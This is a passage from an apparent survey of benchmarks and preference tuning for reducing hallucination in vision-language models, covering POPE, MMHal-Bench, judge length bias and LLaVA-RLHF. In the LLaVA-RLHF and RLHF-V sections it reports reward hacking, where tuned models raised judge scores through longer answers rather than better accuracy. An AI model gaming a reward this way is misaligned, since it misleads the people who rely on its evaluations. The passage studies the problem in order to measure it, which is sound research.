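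POPE treats "yes" as the positive answer. Precision is the share of yes answers that are right, and recall is the share of present objects to which the model says yes. The main score, F1, combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A model that answers yes to every question is right on 1,500 of the 3,000 questions in one split, so its accuracy and precision are both 50%. Its recall is 100%, and its F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or about 67%.

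| Strategy | Accuracy | Recall | F1 | Yes ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always yes | 50% | 100% | 67% | 100% |
| Toss a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always no | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

None of the three uses the picture, yet their F1 scores range from 0 to 67%. In 2023, an early model, MultiModal-GPT, answered yes to every question in the popular and adversarial splits. The yes ratio, the share of questions that a model answers with yes, reveals such behaviour. AMBER computes precision and recall for "no" answers instead of "yes" answers, so a model that becomes more cautious will tend to lose recall on POPE and gain it on AMBER.

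Li and colleagues present POPE as more stable than CHAIR. LLaVA's F1 on POPE stayed between 66.7% and 68.7% over four wordings of the question, while its CHAIRi varied from 10.5% to 18.8% over four prompts. But in their main results LLaVA answered yes to at least 95% of POPE's questions, so its F1 was already close to that of a model that always answers yes and could not vary much. A better test of stability would use a model that answers yes less often.

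It is also unclear how well yes/no answers predict what a model writes unprompted. Li and colleagues found good agreement for two models. InstructBLIP never mentioned in its captions any of the 1,303 objects it had denied, and MiniGPT-4 mentioned only 5 of 1,445. Sun and colleagues, however, found that yes/no results disagreed with detailed descriptions, and Yu and colleagues left such tests out of their evaluation for a similar reason. In AMBER's tests, LLaVA correctly said no to only 4.4% of the questions about absent objects, yet just 11.5% of the objects in its descriptions were wrong. Its descriptions left out most of the absent objects it had said yes to. Preference tuning could therefore reduce wrong yes answers without improving descriptions, or the reverse.

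### Wrong labels in POPE

If a benchmark's label is wrong, a correct answer is marked as an error. For *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people check all 500 POPE photographs and agree on whether each object was present, absent or ambiguous, meaning that the answer depended on how the object was defined. Of the questions labelled "yes", 9.3% asked about an object that wasn't there and another 13.8% were ambiguous. For example, COCO's annotators had labelled a scooter as a motorcycle and parsley as broccoli. Questions labelled "no" were more reliable, with 1.7% wrong and 4.3% ambiguous. Most of the wrong "no" labels involved objects that were hard to see, such as people behind glass.

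Because the errors are concentrated in the "yes" labels, they favour models that readily answer "yes". After Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous questions, the ranking of 17 models changed considerably. The table shows results for three of these models, averaged over the three splits.

| Model | Yes ratio on POPE | F1 and rank, original labels | F1 and rank, corrected labels |
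|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 54.0% | 90.1% (1st) | 91.3% (10th) |
| Ovis2-4B | 46.0% | 89.9% (3rd) | 94.2% (1st) |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 43.7% | 88.7% (12th) | 94.1% (2nd) |

InternVL2.5-78B appeared to miss an average of 254 objects per split with the original labels and 78 with the corrected ones. In most of the apparent misses, the model had correctly said the object was absent, or the question had no clear answer. The original labels therefore made the model look too cautious.

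This matters for preference tuning because a tuned model that says yes less often can get a lower F1 score for giving better answers. About 43% of the questions left in the corrected set have the answer "yes", so a yes ratio slightly below 50% doesn't indicate excessive caution.

When a strong system is tested on POPE, more of its apparent mistakes can come from wrong labels than from wrong answers. *SpecLook* (2026) describes a system that answers easy questions after a single look at the image and examines harder ones more closely. It gave 234 single-look answers that were wrong by POPE's labels. Of these, 137 were right by the corrected labels, and another 41 were answers to questions that Neuhaus and Hein had removed as ambiguous. The remaining 56, less than a quarter, were clear mistakes.

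CHAIR and Object HalBench also use COCO's labels, so they probably share some of these errors. A missing label could affect their scores more than the 1.7% suggests, because POPE picks absent objects by a fixed rule, while a model describing an image tends to mention visible objects, including those the annotators overlooked, such as the person behind glass. CHAIR also counts objects mentioned in human captions as present, so it avoids the error if a caption mentions the overlooked object.

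POPE remains easy for many models even with corrected labels. Many of those that Neuhaus and Hein tested answered more than 90% of both the "yes" and the "no" questions correctly. On the random split, the number of false "yes" answers almost doubled for most models after the correction, because many of them had counted as correct under the original labels. Neuhaus and Hein doubt that this split can still measure such errors reliably.

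### MMHal-Bench and the dispute over its judge

MMHal-Bench covers more kinds of error. Sun and colleagues wrote 96 questions, 12 for each of eight types: attributes, objects that are not there, comparisons, counting, positions, surroundings, full descriptions and a mixed group that includes reading text. GPT-4 rates each answer from 0 to 6. Answers without hallucination score from 3 (uninformative) to 6 (very informative), and any score below 3 counts as a hallucination. Papers report the average score, the hallucination rate or both.

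The GPT-4 available to Sun and colleagues could not accept images, so they gave it the question, the model's answer, a list of object categories in the picture and an answer written by a person. They report that its judgements of whether an answer contained a hallucination matched human judgements in 94% of cases.

Yu and colleagues, however, found that GPT-4 could not reliably detect hallucinations on this test because the written information about the images was incomplete. They kept GPT-4's ratings of how informative each answer was, but had people decide whether the answer contained a hallucination.

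In one worked example from GPT-4's instructions, a model describes a dog under a yellow umbrella on a beach and places it near the water. The example labels the mention of water false on the grounds that there is none in the image. That may be true, but neither the object list nor the human answer confirms it. GPT-4 could reach this verdict only by assuming that anything unmentioned is absent. The instructions later caution that the human answer may be incomplete.

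The 94% agreement is also less impressive than it looks. It was measured on answers from LLaVA-13B and IDEFICS-80B, and GPT-4 rated 84% of LLaVA-13B's answers and 61% of IDEFICS-80B's as hallucinations. If people found similar rates, a judge that called every answer a hallucination would have agreed with them about 72% of the time. Agreement could be lower for a tuned model, which is supposed to make fewer and subtler errors.

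Both groups tested the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-RLHF, which allows a rough comparison. GPT-4 found hallucinations in 57% of the model's answers, and Yu and colleagues' annotators found them in 65.6%. GPT-4's lower figure is what we would expect from Yu and colleagues' objection if GPT-4 accepts details it cannot check. But this is weak evidence, because the difference is about eight answers and the two groups may not have scored identical text.

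On balance, Yu and colleagues make the stronger argument about hallucination rates, because a judge without the image cannot verify a detail that its notes leave out. A judge model that is given the image avoids this problem, but it can also miscount objects or report ones that aren't there. Researchers therefore still need to check how well its judgments match people's on answers from the models being compared.

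MMHal-Bench has three other weaknesses that a better judge would not remove. Sun and colleagues kept only questions on which LLaVA-13B hallucinated, which gives that model an artificially low starting score, so almost any change to it, even one with random effects, could look like progress. The average score also combines accuracy with informativeness. In their results, it rose after preference tuning while the hallucination rate stayed about the same. They also warn that short or evasive answers can score well. For instance, GPT-4 is instructed to accept the answer that the location in the photograph of the Houston airport cannot be determined from the image.

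### Human annotation

Yu and colleagues built MHumanEval so that people would judge both long descriptions and short answers. It contains 50 samples from Object HalBench and all 96 from MMHal-Bench. Annotators mark the wrong parts of each answer and label them as errors about objects, positions, numbers or something else. The score for each type is the share of answers with at least one such error.

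Of LLaVA-1.5-13B's answers, 61.0% contained some type of error and 30.8% contained an object error, so even a perfect check for object errors would have missed about half of the flawed answers. GPT-4V hallucinated in 45.9% of its answers on MHumanEval and 13.6% on Object HalBench.

The hallucination rate per answer doesn't show how many errors each answer contains. Yu and colleagues found that 75% of GPT-4V's errors came from 45.6% of its flawed answers, while the errors of their own tuned model were spread more evenly. Two models with the same rate could therefore make very different numbers of errors. Since the annotators mark each wrong part, researchers can also report the number of errors.

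The main limitation of both tests is their small size, and neither measures coverage. MHumanEval has 146 answers, so at a rate near 60% the 95% margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way. For MMHal-Bench, which has 96 questions and only 12 of each type, it is about 10 points. MHumanEval includes all of MMHal-Bench, so good results on both are not independent confirmations.

### What newer tests change

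Ordinary photographs have become too easy, so several tests from 2025 and 2026 are designed to be harder. Neuhaus and Hein recommend adding DASH-B, which uses the same kind of question as POPE but about absent objects that are more likely to mislead a model. Other tests, such as CounterCount and MissingBench-Verified, alter the picture so that the usual answer is wrong.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *HII-DPO*, remove whole objects from images to build their Masked-Object-Hallucination benchmark (MOH). An object detector finds an object in a COCO photograph, such as a sink in a kitchen, and software covers it, repeating until the detector no longer finds it. Each model then describes the edited image ten times. An image qualifies for a model if at least five of the ten descriptions still mention the covered object. Yang and colleagues kept about 800 images that qualified for LLaVA-1.5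 and all the Qwen-VL models they used.

In one task, the model answers a direct question about the missing object, and in the other it describes the image freely. The hallucination rate for each task is the share of answers that claim the object is there. Yang and colleagues prefer this to CHAIRi, which a model can lower by repeating correct objects. Using the same images for both tasks also helps show whether a model that denies an object when asked will leave it out of a description, a question POPE leaves open.

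Like MMHal-Bench, MOH uses images chosen because particular models failed on them. Its rates are therefore a poor guide to ordinary use, and LLaVA-1.5 again performs poorly before tuning. The covered area may also lead a model to infer that something is hidden there. Yang and colleagues made their preference pairs with the same masking method, though from different photographs, so the test probably favors their tuned models over those of other groups.

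Other tests cover more than objects. *H-POPE* (2024) extends POPE's questions to attributes, using labels from six image collections. OmniHallu covers individual claims in free-form answers. The errors these tests measure are closer to what a user would call a mistake, but the tests require more annotation and leave more borderline cases.

*Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?* (Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) keeps the existing tests but recommends reporting hallucination, informativeness and general ability together. The study applied six methods that reduce hallucination without retraining to three models with about 7 billion parameters each. Lower hallucination tended to come with lower coverage. The correlation was 0.73 between CHAIRs and recall, and 0.70 between Hal and Cover on AMBER. The trade-off is not inevitable, since two methods lowered hallucination on CHAIR while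 preserving recall. The study did not test preference tuning, but a cautious model would score better on the hallucination measures whatever made it cautious.

### Which combination to report

AMBER is the best of the older automatic tests for free descriptions because it has a larger vocabulary and its own labels. A paper that uses it should report CHAIR, Hal and Cover, along with the average number of words per description. A paper that uses COCO photographs instead should report CHAIRi, recall and the share of distinct objects mentioned that are wrong. In either case, the paper should run both the base model and the tuned model afresh, with the same prompt and length limit, rather than copy numbers from elsewhere. If coverage fell after tuning, it should also compare the two models at equal coverage.

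Evaluations with yes/no questions should use the corrected POPE labels. Separate accuracy scores for the "yes" questions and the "no" questions are easier to interpret than F1 and show whether a model has merely shifted towards one answer. POPE is now easy for strong models, so evaluations should also include a harder set such as DASH-B.

No automatic test in this group reliably catches wrong positions, numbers and guesses in free text, so a claim that a model hallucinates less in general needs human annotation. The annotators should not know which model wrote which answer, and should count the errors in each answer as well as the number of flawed answers. Most papers give too little weight to sample size. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in flawed answers from 60% to 50%, at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about 390 answers from each model, though fewer may do if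 both models answer the same questions. If annotating that many answers is too expensive, a judge model that sees the images can score the full set while people check a random sample of its scores for each model, to show whether the judge is equally accurate on both.

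## Measuring answers that are too short, off the question or badly formatted

An answer without hallucinations can still be of little use. Suppose the bakery in the earlier photograph has an "Open" sign on its door, and a user asks, "Is the bakery open? Explain in one or two sentences how you can tell." The table lists some poor answers, and CHAIR would not detect an absent object in any of them.

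| Failure | Example | What can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Too short | "Yes." | Words per answer, informativeness rating |
| Off the question | "A woman in a green raincoat is standing beside a bicycle." | Relevance rating by a judge who has the question |
| Wrong format | A bulleted list of six reasons | Automatic check of the stated limit |
| Evasion | "I can't tell from a photograph." | Share of answerable questions that the model declines |
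| Excess length or repetition | Five sentences that all mention the sign | Words per answer, share of repeated phrases |

### How training data causes these failures

Most datasets for visual question answering (VQA) pair a picture and a question with an answer of one or a few words. A model trained on them learns the style of the answers as well as their content. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Visual Instruction Tuning with Polite Flamingo* that this happens even when developers freeze the language model and train only the connector, because the connector's output acts like a prompt and can change how the language model writes.

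InstructBLIP, which was trained on such datasets, led many image benchmarks in 2023 but came second to last in Multi-Modality Arena, a platform that ranks models by users' ratings. In an example from the LLaVA-1.5 paper by Liu and colleagues, InstructBLIP answers only "yes" when a user asks whether a picture is unusual and requests a detailed explanation.

According to Chen and colleagues, a model tuned only on captioned pictures tends to describe the picture even when the user has asked a specific question about it. The description may be accurate, so it could still score well on a hallucination test.

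Chen and colleagues call the abilities lost in this way a "multi-modal alignment tax". If P(T, f) is the score of model f on task T, the tax is

tax = Σ [P(T, language model alone) − P(T, multimodal model)]

where the sum runs over the tasks tested. "Alignment" here means connecting images to a language model, which happens before preference tuning. Other papers use "alignment tax" for abilities lost during preference tuning. The part of the tax that most concerned Chen and colleagues was a loss of "politeness", their word for a natural and appropriate style of answering.

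To avoid this loss, they rewrote the terse answers before training on them. They took good answers from ChatGPT and GPT-4, automatically made them worse, and trained a model called Polite Flamingo to restore the good versions. Polite Flamingo then rewrote answers from 37 datasets, and about 970,000 of the rewritten answers passed the quality filters. A reward model trained on human preferences scored the datasets' original answers at −2.42 and the rewritten ones at −0.50.

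The reward model was given only the text, so it could not be used to check whether an added explanation was true. Polite Flamingo sometimes changed a correct answer or added hallucinated content, and the filters may have missed some cases. When Chen and colleagues trained a chat model on the original annotations instead, its accuracy on VQA questions rose slightly but its politeness score dropped sharply, so the terser model would have ranked higher on accuracy alone.

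### Stating the wanted format in the prompt

Liu and colleagues used a simpler remedy for LLaVA-1.5. They argued that a prompt of the form "Q: … A: …" doesn't show whether the user wants one word or a paragraph, so a model trained on many short answers starts to give them everywhere. They therefore added a request for "a single word or phrase" to short-answer questions, and a request for the letter of the correct option to multiple-choice questions. The model can then learn to associate one-word answers with such requests.

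The language model could already follow such a format request to some extent before any training on visual instructions. After the joining stage, Liu and colleagues asked it the colour of a man's shirt. It replied in a full sentence to the plain question, but replied "Yellow" when they added the format request.

Their figures show a clear benefit for short answers. Adding VQA-v2, a large VQA dataset, raised the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA's score on MME, a test made of yes/no questions, from 809.6 to 1197.0, and the format request raised it to 1323.8. On MM-Vet, which they used to test natural conversation, the score rose from 25.5 to 27.7 with the new data but fell to 26.3 with the format request, so these figures don't show that the request protects conversational ability.

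The finished model is better evidence. LLaVA-1.5-7B was trained on several short-answer datasets and still scored 65.4 on the chat test LLaVA-Wild, compared with 62.8 for the first LLaVA. The format request may explain only part of the improvement, because the newer model also had a higher image resolution and extra text conversations in its training data.

The mix of data probably matters too. InstructBLIP's developers had also added requests for short answers to their prompts. Chen and colleagues believe this failed because short answers made up so much of the training data that the model ignored the requests.

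### A lower hallucination score from worse answers

Sun and colleagues showed that short-answer data can badly distort the results of a hallucination test. Before any preference tuning, they added three datasets to the instruction data of a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA, first one at a time and then together. They measured chat quality with LLaVA-Bench, in which GPT-4 rates a model's answers relative to those of a text-only GPT-4. A score of 100 means the ratings are equal. The MMHal-Bench column gives the average score on a scale from 0 to 6.

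| Added data | POPE (F1) | MMHal-Bench | LLaVA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.0 | 1.3 | 81.0 |
| 83,000 yes/no questions from VQA-v2 | 82.0 | 2.0 | 30.4 |
| 16,000 multiple-choice questions from A-OKVQA | 79.8 | 1.1 | 34.7 |
| 23,000 captions from Flickr30k | 77.6 | 1.5 | 46.6 |
| All three | 82.7 | 1.8 | 86.3 |

With the yes/no questions alone, both hallucination scores (POPE and MMHal-Bench) improved, but the chat score fell by more than half. Someone who checked only the hallucination scores would have concluded that the model had improved. It scored 2.0 on MMHal-Bench, almost as high as the preference-tuned LLaVA-RLHF, which scored 2.1 on that benchmark and 94.1 on LLaVA-Bench.

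POPE consists of yes/no questions, so some of the gain may come from practice with the format. On MMHal-Bench, short or evasive answers can score well because they risk fewer mistakes, so Sun and colleagues recommend using it together with LLaVA-Bench. Short-answer data doesn't always improve the MMHal-Bench score, though. The multiple-choice questions lowered both that score and the chat score.

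The scores in the first row match those of the original LLaVA, which was trained on 158,000 examples. The mixtures seem to have included only 98,000 of these, but that cannot explain the collapse in chat quality, because the model trained on all three datasets had the same reduced set and scored 86.3. Sun and colleagues don't explain why the combination worked so much better than its parts. Perhaps having several answer formats forced the model to use the question to choose the right one, while a single added format was easy to apply to every question.

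### Measuring length, relevance and evasion

The average number of words per answer is easy to report and needs no judge, but the right length depends on the request. "Yellow" is a good answer when the user asks what colour a shirt is, but not when they ask for a description, so the average should be reported separately for short-answer questions and open requests.

In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) define informativeness as how far an answer goes beyond a minimal reply by adding explanations, facts, context or examples. They had GPT-4o choose the more informative of two answers without seeing the picture and told it to ignore correctness. Judging informativeness and correctness separately shows whether a model has become more accurate, more detailed or both.

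To rate relevance, a judge must compare the answer with the question, since an accurate caption can still fail to address it. Annotators for *M2-omni* (2025), a model that handles images, video and sound, considered relevance, fluency, richness of content and format when choosing the better of two answers. But a preference pair records only the overall winner, so annotators would have to rate each quality separately to show which of the four improved after tuning. Rankings based on users' votes, such as Multi-Modality Arena's, have the same limitation. They can show that people dislike using a model, as they did with InstructBLIP, but not why people dislike it.

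Evasion is harder to measure because declining is sometimes correct. In one example from Zou and colleagues, a user asks for the name of a park that the picture doesn't show. A test therefore needs both answerable and unanswerable questions, with a separate refusal rate for each. The refusal rate should be close to zero on answerable questions and close to 100% on unanswerable ones. A model that always declines would have a hallucination rate of zero but a refusal rate of 100% on both.

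Models can also be too willing to comply. *VCIFBench* (2026), which tests instruction following for video, includes Conflict-100, a set of requests whose requirements cannot all be met. Models showed a strong tendency to attempt these requests anyway.

Evaluators can detect repetition by counting repeated phrases and answers that reach the length limit. Polite Flamingo sometimes failed to produce the token that ends an answer and repeated itself endlessly. CHAIRi is not a useful measure of repetition, because repetition can lower the score.

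### Instruction-following tests

IFEval, a text-only test, uses requirements on length, keywords and format because a program can check them. *MIA-Bench* (2024) pairs 400 images with prompts that combine several requirements, such as a length limit and a genre. According to *MME-Survey* (2024), GPT-4o scored 88.58 on MIA-Bench, and the best open model, with 110 billion parameters, scored 79.84. By April 2025 an open model with only 8 billion parameters, InternVL2.5-8B, had reached 88.5, so the test no longer separated strong models well.

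Ding, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *MM-IFEngine*, built a harder test called MM-IFEval. It has 400 questions with an average of 5.1 constraints each, compared with 2.6 on MIA-Bench. It checks them in three ways:

- For a limit such as "between 20 and 30 words", a language model extracts the two numbers from the instruction and a program counts the words.
- For a requirement such as using a word or its synonyms twice, a judge model decides directly.
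- For tone or role-play, the tested model answers with and without the constraint, and a judge decides whether the constraint made a difference in the right direction.

The program makes scoring more dependable, since even GPT-4o is unreliable at counting words. But 300 of the 400 questions test constraints on the text, and a model could meet many of these while describing the wrong scene. The other 100 require a close look at the picture and have known answers. GPT-4o's combined score was 64.6%, but it scored 71.5% on the text questions and only 44.0% on the picture questions. *Empowering Reliable Visual-Centric Instruction Following in MLLMs* (2026) adds VC-IFEval, a test that focuses on instructions tied to the image.

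*MMMT-IF* (2024) makes instructions harder to keep track of by spreading them over several turns of a conversation about images, and it checks all of them with code. The models had more trouble finding the instructions in earlier turns than carrying them out. *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026) covers Chinese and English, with checking rules that allow for differences between the languages.

### Judges that favour long answers

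Many chat scores come from judge models, which may rate an answer higher because it is longer. *Flex-Judge* (2025) cites earlier findings that GPT-4V and Gemini tended to favour longer answers over concise, correct ones. Preference tuning can therefore raise scores by making answers longer. Sun and colleagues noticed that models tuned with reinforcement learning often became wordier, which also tended to add hallucinations. In one experiment with an ordinary reward model, the LLaVA-Bench score rose from 86.3 to 93.4 while the MMHal-Bench score stayed at 1.8. They attributed this to longer answers that the reward model scored highly, and added a length penalty to their own method.

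Zou and colleagues measure a judge's length bias by comparing its choices with those of people:

length bias = accuracy when people prefer the longer answer − accuracy when people prefer the shorter answer

A judge that agrees with people 80% of the time in the first case and 50% in the second has a bias of 30 percentage points. Zou and colleagues calculated informativeness bias the same way, using the more informative answer in place of the longer one, and found it to be consistently stronger than length bias. The table shows the informativeness bias of four judges on MLLM-as-a-Judge, a collection of human preferences, before and after the researchers made the answers equal in length.

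| Judge model | Original answers | Equal lengths |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0 points | 44.6 points |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 40.6 points | 33.7 points |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 52.9 points | 40.2 points |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 60.2 points | 36.7 points |

Length control helped, but most of the bias remained. The judges also made little use of the picture, since removing it lowered GPT-4o's agreement with people only from 66.5% to 65.5%. The bias inflated the judges' accuracy because people preferred the more informative answer in 68% of the cases. When Zou and colleagues balanced these cases with ones where people preferred the less informative answer, accuracy fell to around 55%, close to chance.

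Some of the gap could arise because cases where the plainer answer is better are harder, since the judge has to spot an error. But the judges often answered the same questions correctly when asked directly, so an inability to see the error doesn't explain the whole gap. Zou and colleagues improved accuracy by up to 9.8% by having the judge first correct the candidate answers against the picture, then compare the originals with the corrected version.

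The bias also differs between judges. *Judging the Judges* (2026), which tested language-model judges, found that a Llama model and two others preferred answers padded with filler, GPT-4o was almost neutral, and Claude slightly preferred the shorter version. All of them correctly preferred complete answers to truncated ones. An unrelated paper with the same main title, *Judging the Judges* (2025), tested models that judge answers about charts. LLaVA-Critic-7B was the most accurate but also had the highest length bias, so a judge can be accurate overall and still be biased by length.

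Length bias doesn't always change a ranking. *AudioJudge* (2025) found that every audio judge it tested preferred longer spoken answers when people had rated two answers equally. The ranking of systems still agreed closely with the human ranking, because the bias mainly affected close cases and didn't favour any particular system. The bias is more likely to distort a comparison between a base model and its tuned version, since tuning may make nearly all the answers longer.

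One way to control for length is to compare only answers of similar length. Another is to fit a simple model to all the judge's choices:

P(judge prefers the tuned model) = σ(a + b · d)

Here d is how much longer the tuned model's answer is, b is the effect of length on the judge, a is the advantage that remains at equal length, and σ is the same function as in the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose the fit gives a = 0.1 and b = 0.8, with d measured in units of 50 words. If the tuned model's answers are 50 words longer, the judge prefers them about 71% of the time. At equal length, it would prefer them about 52% of the time, so nearly all of the apparent improvement came from length.

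Correcting for length can also remove a real gain. If the base model answered only "yes" when asked for an explanation, a longer answer that gives the explanation is an improvement. A fair report gives the preference rate with and without length control, and the average word count. Evaluators should also test the judge on cases where the shorter answer is better. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) does this by pairing a bare correct answer with a long, persuasive but incorrect chain of reasoning.

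### Results before and after preference tuning

Few studies measure these failures before and after preference tuning. Wang, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction-Oriented Preference Alignment for Enhancing Multi-Modal Comprehension Capability of MLLMs*, observe that existing methods mostly target hallucination. The available results cover instruction following much better than they cover answers that are too short, irrelevant or evasive.

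Ding and colleagues provide the clearest comparison, using 23,000 preference pairs they made. A 78-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen answers from the full instructions, and the researchers discarded those that met too few of the constraints. Qwen2-VL-7B wrote the rejected answers from the same requests without the constraints. The researchers then tuned two models with DPO and, for comparison, trained the same two models to imitate a similar set of good answers.

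| Model and training | MM-IFEval | MIA-Bench | IFEval | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3-8B, base | 39.7 | 83.3 | 50.7 | 87.2 |
| Imitation | 49.2 | 86.5 | 56.3 | 88.8 |
| DPO | 49.3 | 90.0 | 69.1 | 86.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, base | 42.0 | 80.5 | 47.4 | 86.3 |
| Imitation | 52.3 | 87.7 | 52.6 | 89.2 |
| DPO | 52.2 | 88.1 | 59.7 | 85.7 |

DPO improved instruction following on all three tests and hardly changed the average over eight general tests. But on MM-IFEval, imitation worked just as well, so that gain may come mainly from the stronger model's answers. DPO clearly beat imitation only on IFEval, which is text-only. On MM-IFEval's picture questions, DPO left LLaVA-NeXT at 21.0% and raised Qwen2-VL from 40.0% to 43.0%, a difference of three questions. POPE scores fell slightly for both models, so learning to follow a format did not reduce hallucination. The later conference version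 by Ding and colleagues reports somewhat different gains of 11.8, 7.7 and 10.5 points on the three instruction tests.

The size of the gain depended on how the rejected answers were produced. For Qwen2-VL, the average over the three instruction tests rose from 56.6 to 66.7 when the rejected answers ignored every constraint, but only to 63.4 when they came from a model that had the full instructions and no picture. *Empowering Reliable Visual-Centric Instruction Following in MLLMs* also found that the first kind of rejected answer worked better than the second.

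*VCIFBench* reports that DPO improved two newer models, raising the instruction-level score of Qwen3-VL-8B by 5.9 points and MiniCPM-o-4.5 by 7.5 points on its main video set, with a modest improvement on MM-IFEval. The reinforcement learning that Qwen3-VL received before release had therefore left room for improvement.

It is less clear whether preference pairs are the best way to teach checkable instructions. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) compared DPO with reinforcement learning that rewards a model when a program confirms it has met the constraints. The reinforcement learning consistently did better with the same text prompts and starting model. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that preference tuning with a judge model matched this kind of reinforcement learning on IFEval and came within two points of it on Multi-IF, another text test. Its judge scored answers by how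 well they served the request, whereas the DPO pairs in the 2025 paper came from five other models and differed in whether they met every constraint. Either difference could explain why preference tuning did better in *Apertus 1.5*. Neither comparison tested answers about images.

*MM-RLHF* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports a 19.5% improvement in the conversational ability of LLaVA-OneVision-7B after tuning with human preferences. A combined chat score like this can't show whether the answers became more relevant, more detailed or simply longer.

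Gao, Johnson and colleagues (2025) claim in *M3PO* that their method raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's instruction-following score from 68.3 to 71.8, but this is weak evidence. They don't describe the instruction-following test, and their "human preference" scores come from a model rather than people. Further imitation training alone reached 70.15, so preference tuning added less than two points. They also report scores of 1345.2 for the base model and 1402.3 for the tuned model on what appears to be MME, both well below the 1510.7 that Liu and colleagues reported for the base model.

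## Preference tuning from human judgements

Two projects from 2023 established two ways of using human feedback to reduce hallucination in answers about images. For LLaVA-RLHF, people chose the better of two answers, while for RLHF-V they rewrote the wrong parts of a single answer. *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization* (2025) sorts later preference data into much the same two groups, ranking and correction, including data for which a model replaced the human annotators.

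### Ranking whole answers: LLaVA-RLHF

Sun and colleagues started from LLaVA-SFT+, their own instruction-tuned model, trained on LLaVA conversations plus short answers and captions. They had it write new final answers for 10,000 conversations outside its training data, then showed crowdworkers the image and two answers. The workers chose the answer with fewer hallucinations, or the more helpful one if the two were equal in that respect. The 10,000 comparisons cost about $3,000.

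A preference label doesn't record the errors in the preferred answer. In one example from the workers' instructions, both answers describe a crowded street. The first mentions an Apple store and parked vehicles that are not there, and the second mentions a man with an umbrella, although nobody is holding one. The instructions reasonably mark the second as having fewer hallucinations, but a reward model trained on this pair learns to prefer an answer that includes the false umbrella.

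Sun and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on the comparisons, then used it for reinforcement learning on 72,000 prompts. Because an ordinary reward model sometimes missed hallucinations, they also gave theirs five human-written captions for each COCO photograph, or three human-written explanations of the correct answer for each question from the A-OKVQA dataset. The chat model never received this text. If it mentioned an oven that appeared in none of the captions, the reward model had some evidence for giving a lower score.

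They added fixed rewards as well: 2 points for a correct answer where the dataset supplied one, −8 for an unfinished answer, and a term for length:

length term = c × (tokens in the answer / 896)

The constant c was −10 for general questions, −40 for detailed descriptions and +2.5 for complex reasoning questions. An answer of 224 tokens, a quarter of the maximum, therefore lost 2.5 points on a general question and 10 on a description, but gained about 0.6 on a reasoning question.

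### How longer answers raised the reward

The table compares versions of the 7-billion-parameter chat model. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, and ordinary RLHF uses a reward model without captions.

| Training | POPE (F1) | LLaVA-Bench (chat) | MMHal-Bench (score, 0 to 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-SFT+, base | 82.7 | 86.3 | 1.8 |
| Ordinary RLHF, 7B reward model | 82.7 | 87.8 | 1.8 |
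| Ordinary RLHF, 13B reward model | 82.7 | 93.4 | 1.8 |
| RLHF with captions, 13B reward model | 81.5 | 94.1 | 2.1 |

The chat score rose without any gain on MMHal-Bench, which Sun and colleagues attribute to reward hacking through longer answers. This is plausible, since the workers broke ties by choosing the more helpful answer, and helpful answers are often longer. But the researchers don't report average answer lengths, so we can't check how much longer the answers became.

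The caption-aided version did better on both tests. The captions may not account for all of the improvement, because Sun and colleagues introduced them along with the reward for correct answers and the length term, and didn't test each part separately. The length term may have helped the chat score, because the biggest gain on LLaVA-Bench was in complex reasoning, the one category where longer answers received a bonus. The complex reasoning score rose from 95.0 to 109.5, while conversation rose from 88.8 to 93.0 and detailed description from 74.6 to 79.0.

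The gain on MMHal-Bench also looks weaker in the detailed results. At 7 billion parameters, the average score rose from 1.76 to 2.05, but the share of answers with a hallucination went from 67% to 68%. At 13 billion, the score rose from 2.43 to 2.53 and the share from 55% to 57%. The score also rewards informative answers, so it can rise without a gain in accuracy. LLaVA-RLHF may still have made fewer errors per answer, which the benchmark doesn't count. On POPE, the smaller model's yes ratio fell from 47.1% to 41.8% with little change in accuracy, so it mainly became more likely to answer "no".

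Later tests by other groups don't settle the matter because none included LLaVA-SFT+. Yu and colleagues had people check the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-RLHF on MHumanEval and found errors in 72.6% of its answers, compared with 80.8% for the original LLaVA. *Aligning with Your Own Voice* (2026) used a version of MMHal-Bench whose judge sees the image, which avoids the main objection to the original judge. LLaVA-RLHF hallucinated in 78% of its answers and LLaVA-1.5-7B in 58%. This gap doesn't show that preference tuning did harm, because LLaVA-1.5 is a newer model with different instruction data, but it suggests that better instruction tuning helped more than this round of human feedback.

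### Correcting the wrong words: RLHF-V

Yu and colleagues see two problems with rankings. If one answer misreads a clock and the other invents a person, annotators often disagree about which is better. And even when they agree, the label doesn't reveal what time the clock shows. The researchers describe the difference between a chosen and a rejected answer as a sum of three parts:

Y = Yₚ + Yₛ + Yₙ

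Yₚ is the real improvement, such as getting the time right. Yₛ is any shallow pattern that happens to occur with the chosen answers, such as a favourite word, and Yₙ is random variation in wording. Learning Yₛ can lead to reward hacking, while Yₙ only slows learning.

Annotators rewrote the false segments in about 1,400 answers from Muffin, the base model. Each original became the rejected answer, and its corrected version became the chosen one. Correction removes most of Yₛ and Yₙ because the two answers differ only where something was wrong. In ordinary DPO, every word before the first correction has the same probability in both answers and cancels out of the margin, so training concentrates on the text from the first error onwards.

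Yu and colleagues then gave the corrected segments extra weight. They replaced the log-probability of an answer in the DPO loss with

(1/N) [ Σ log p(unchanged tokens) + γ Σ log p(corrected tokens) ]

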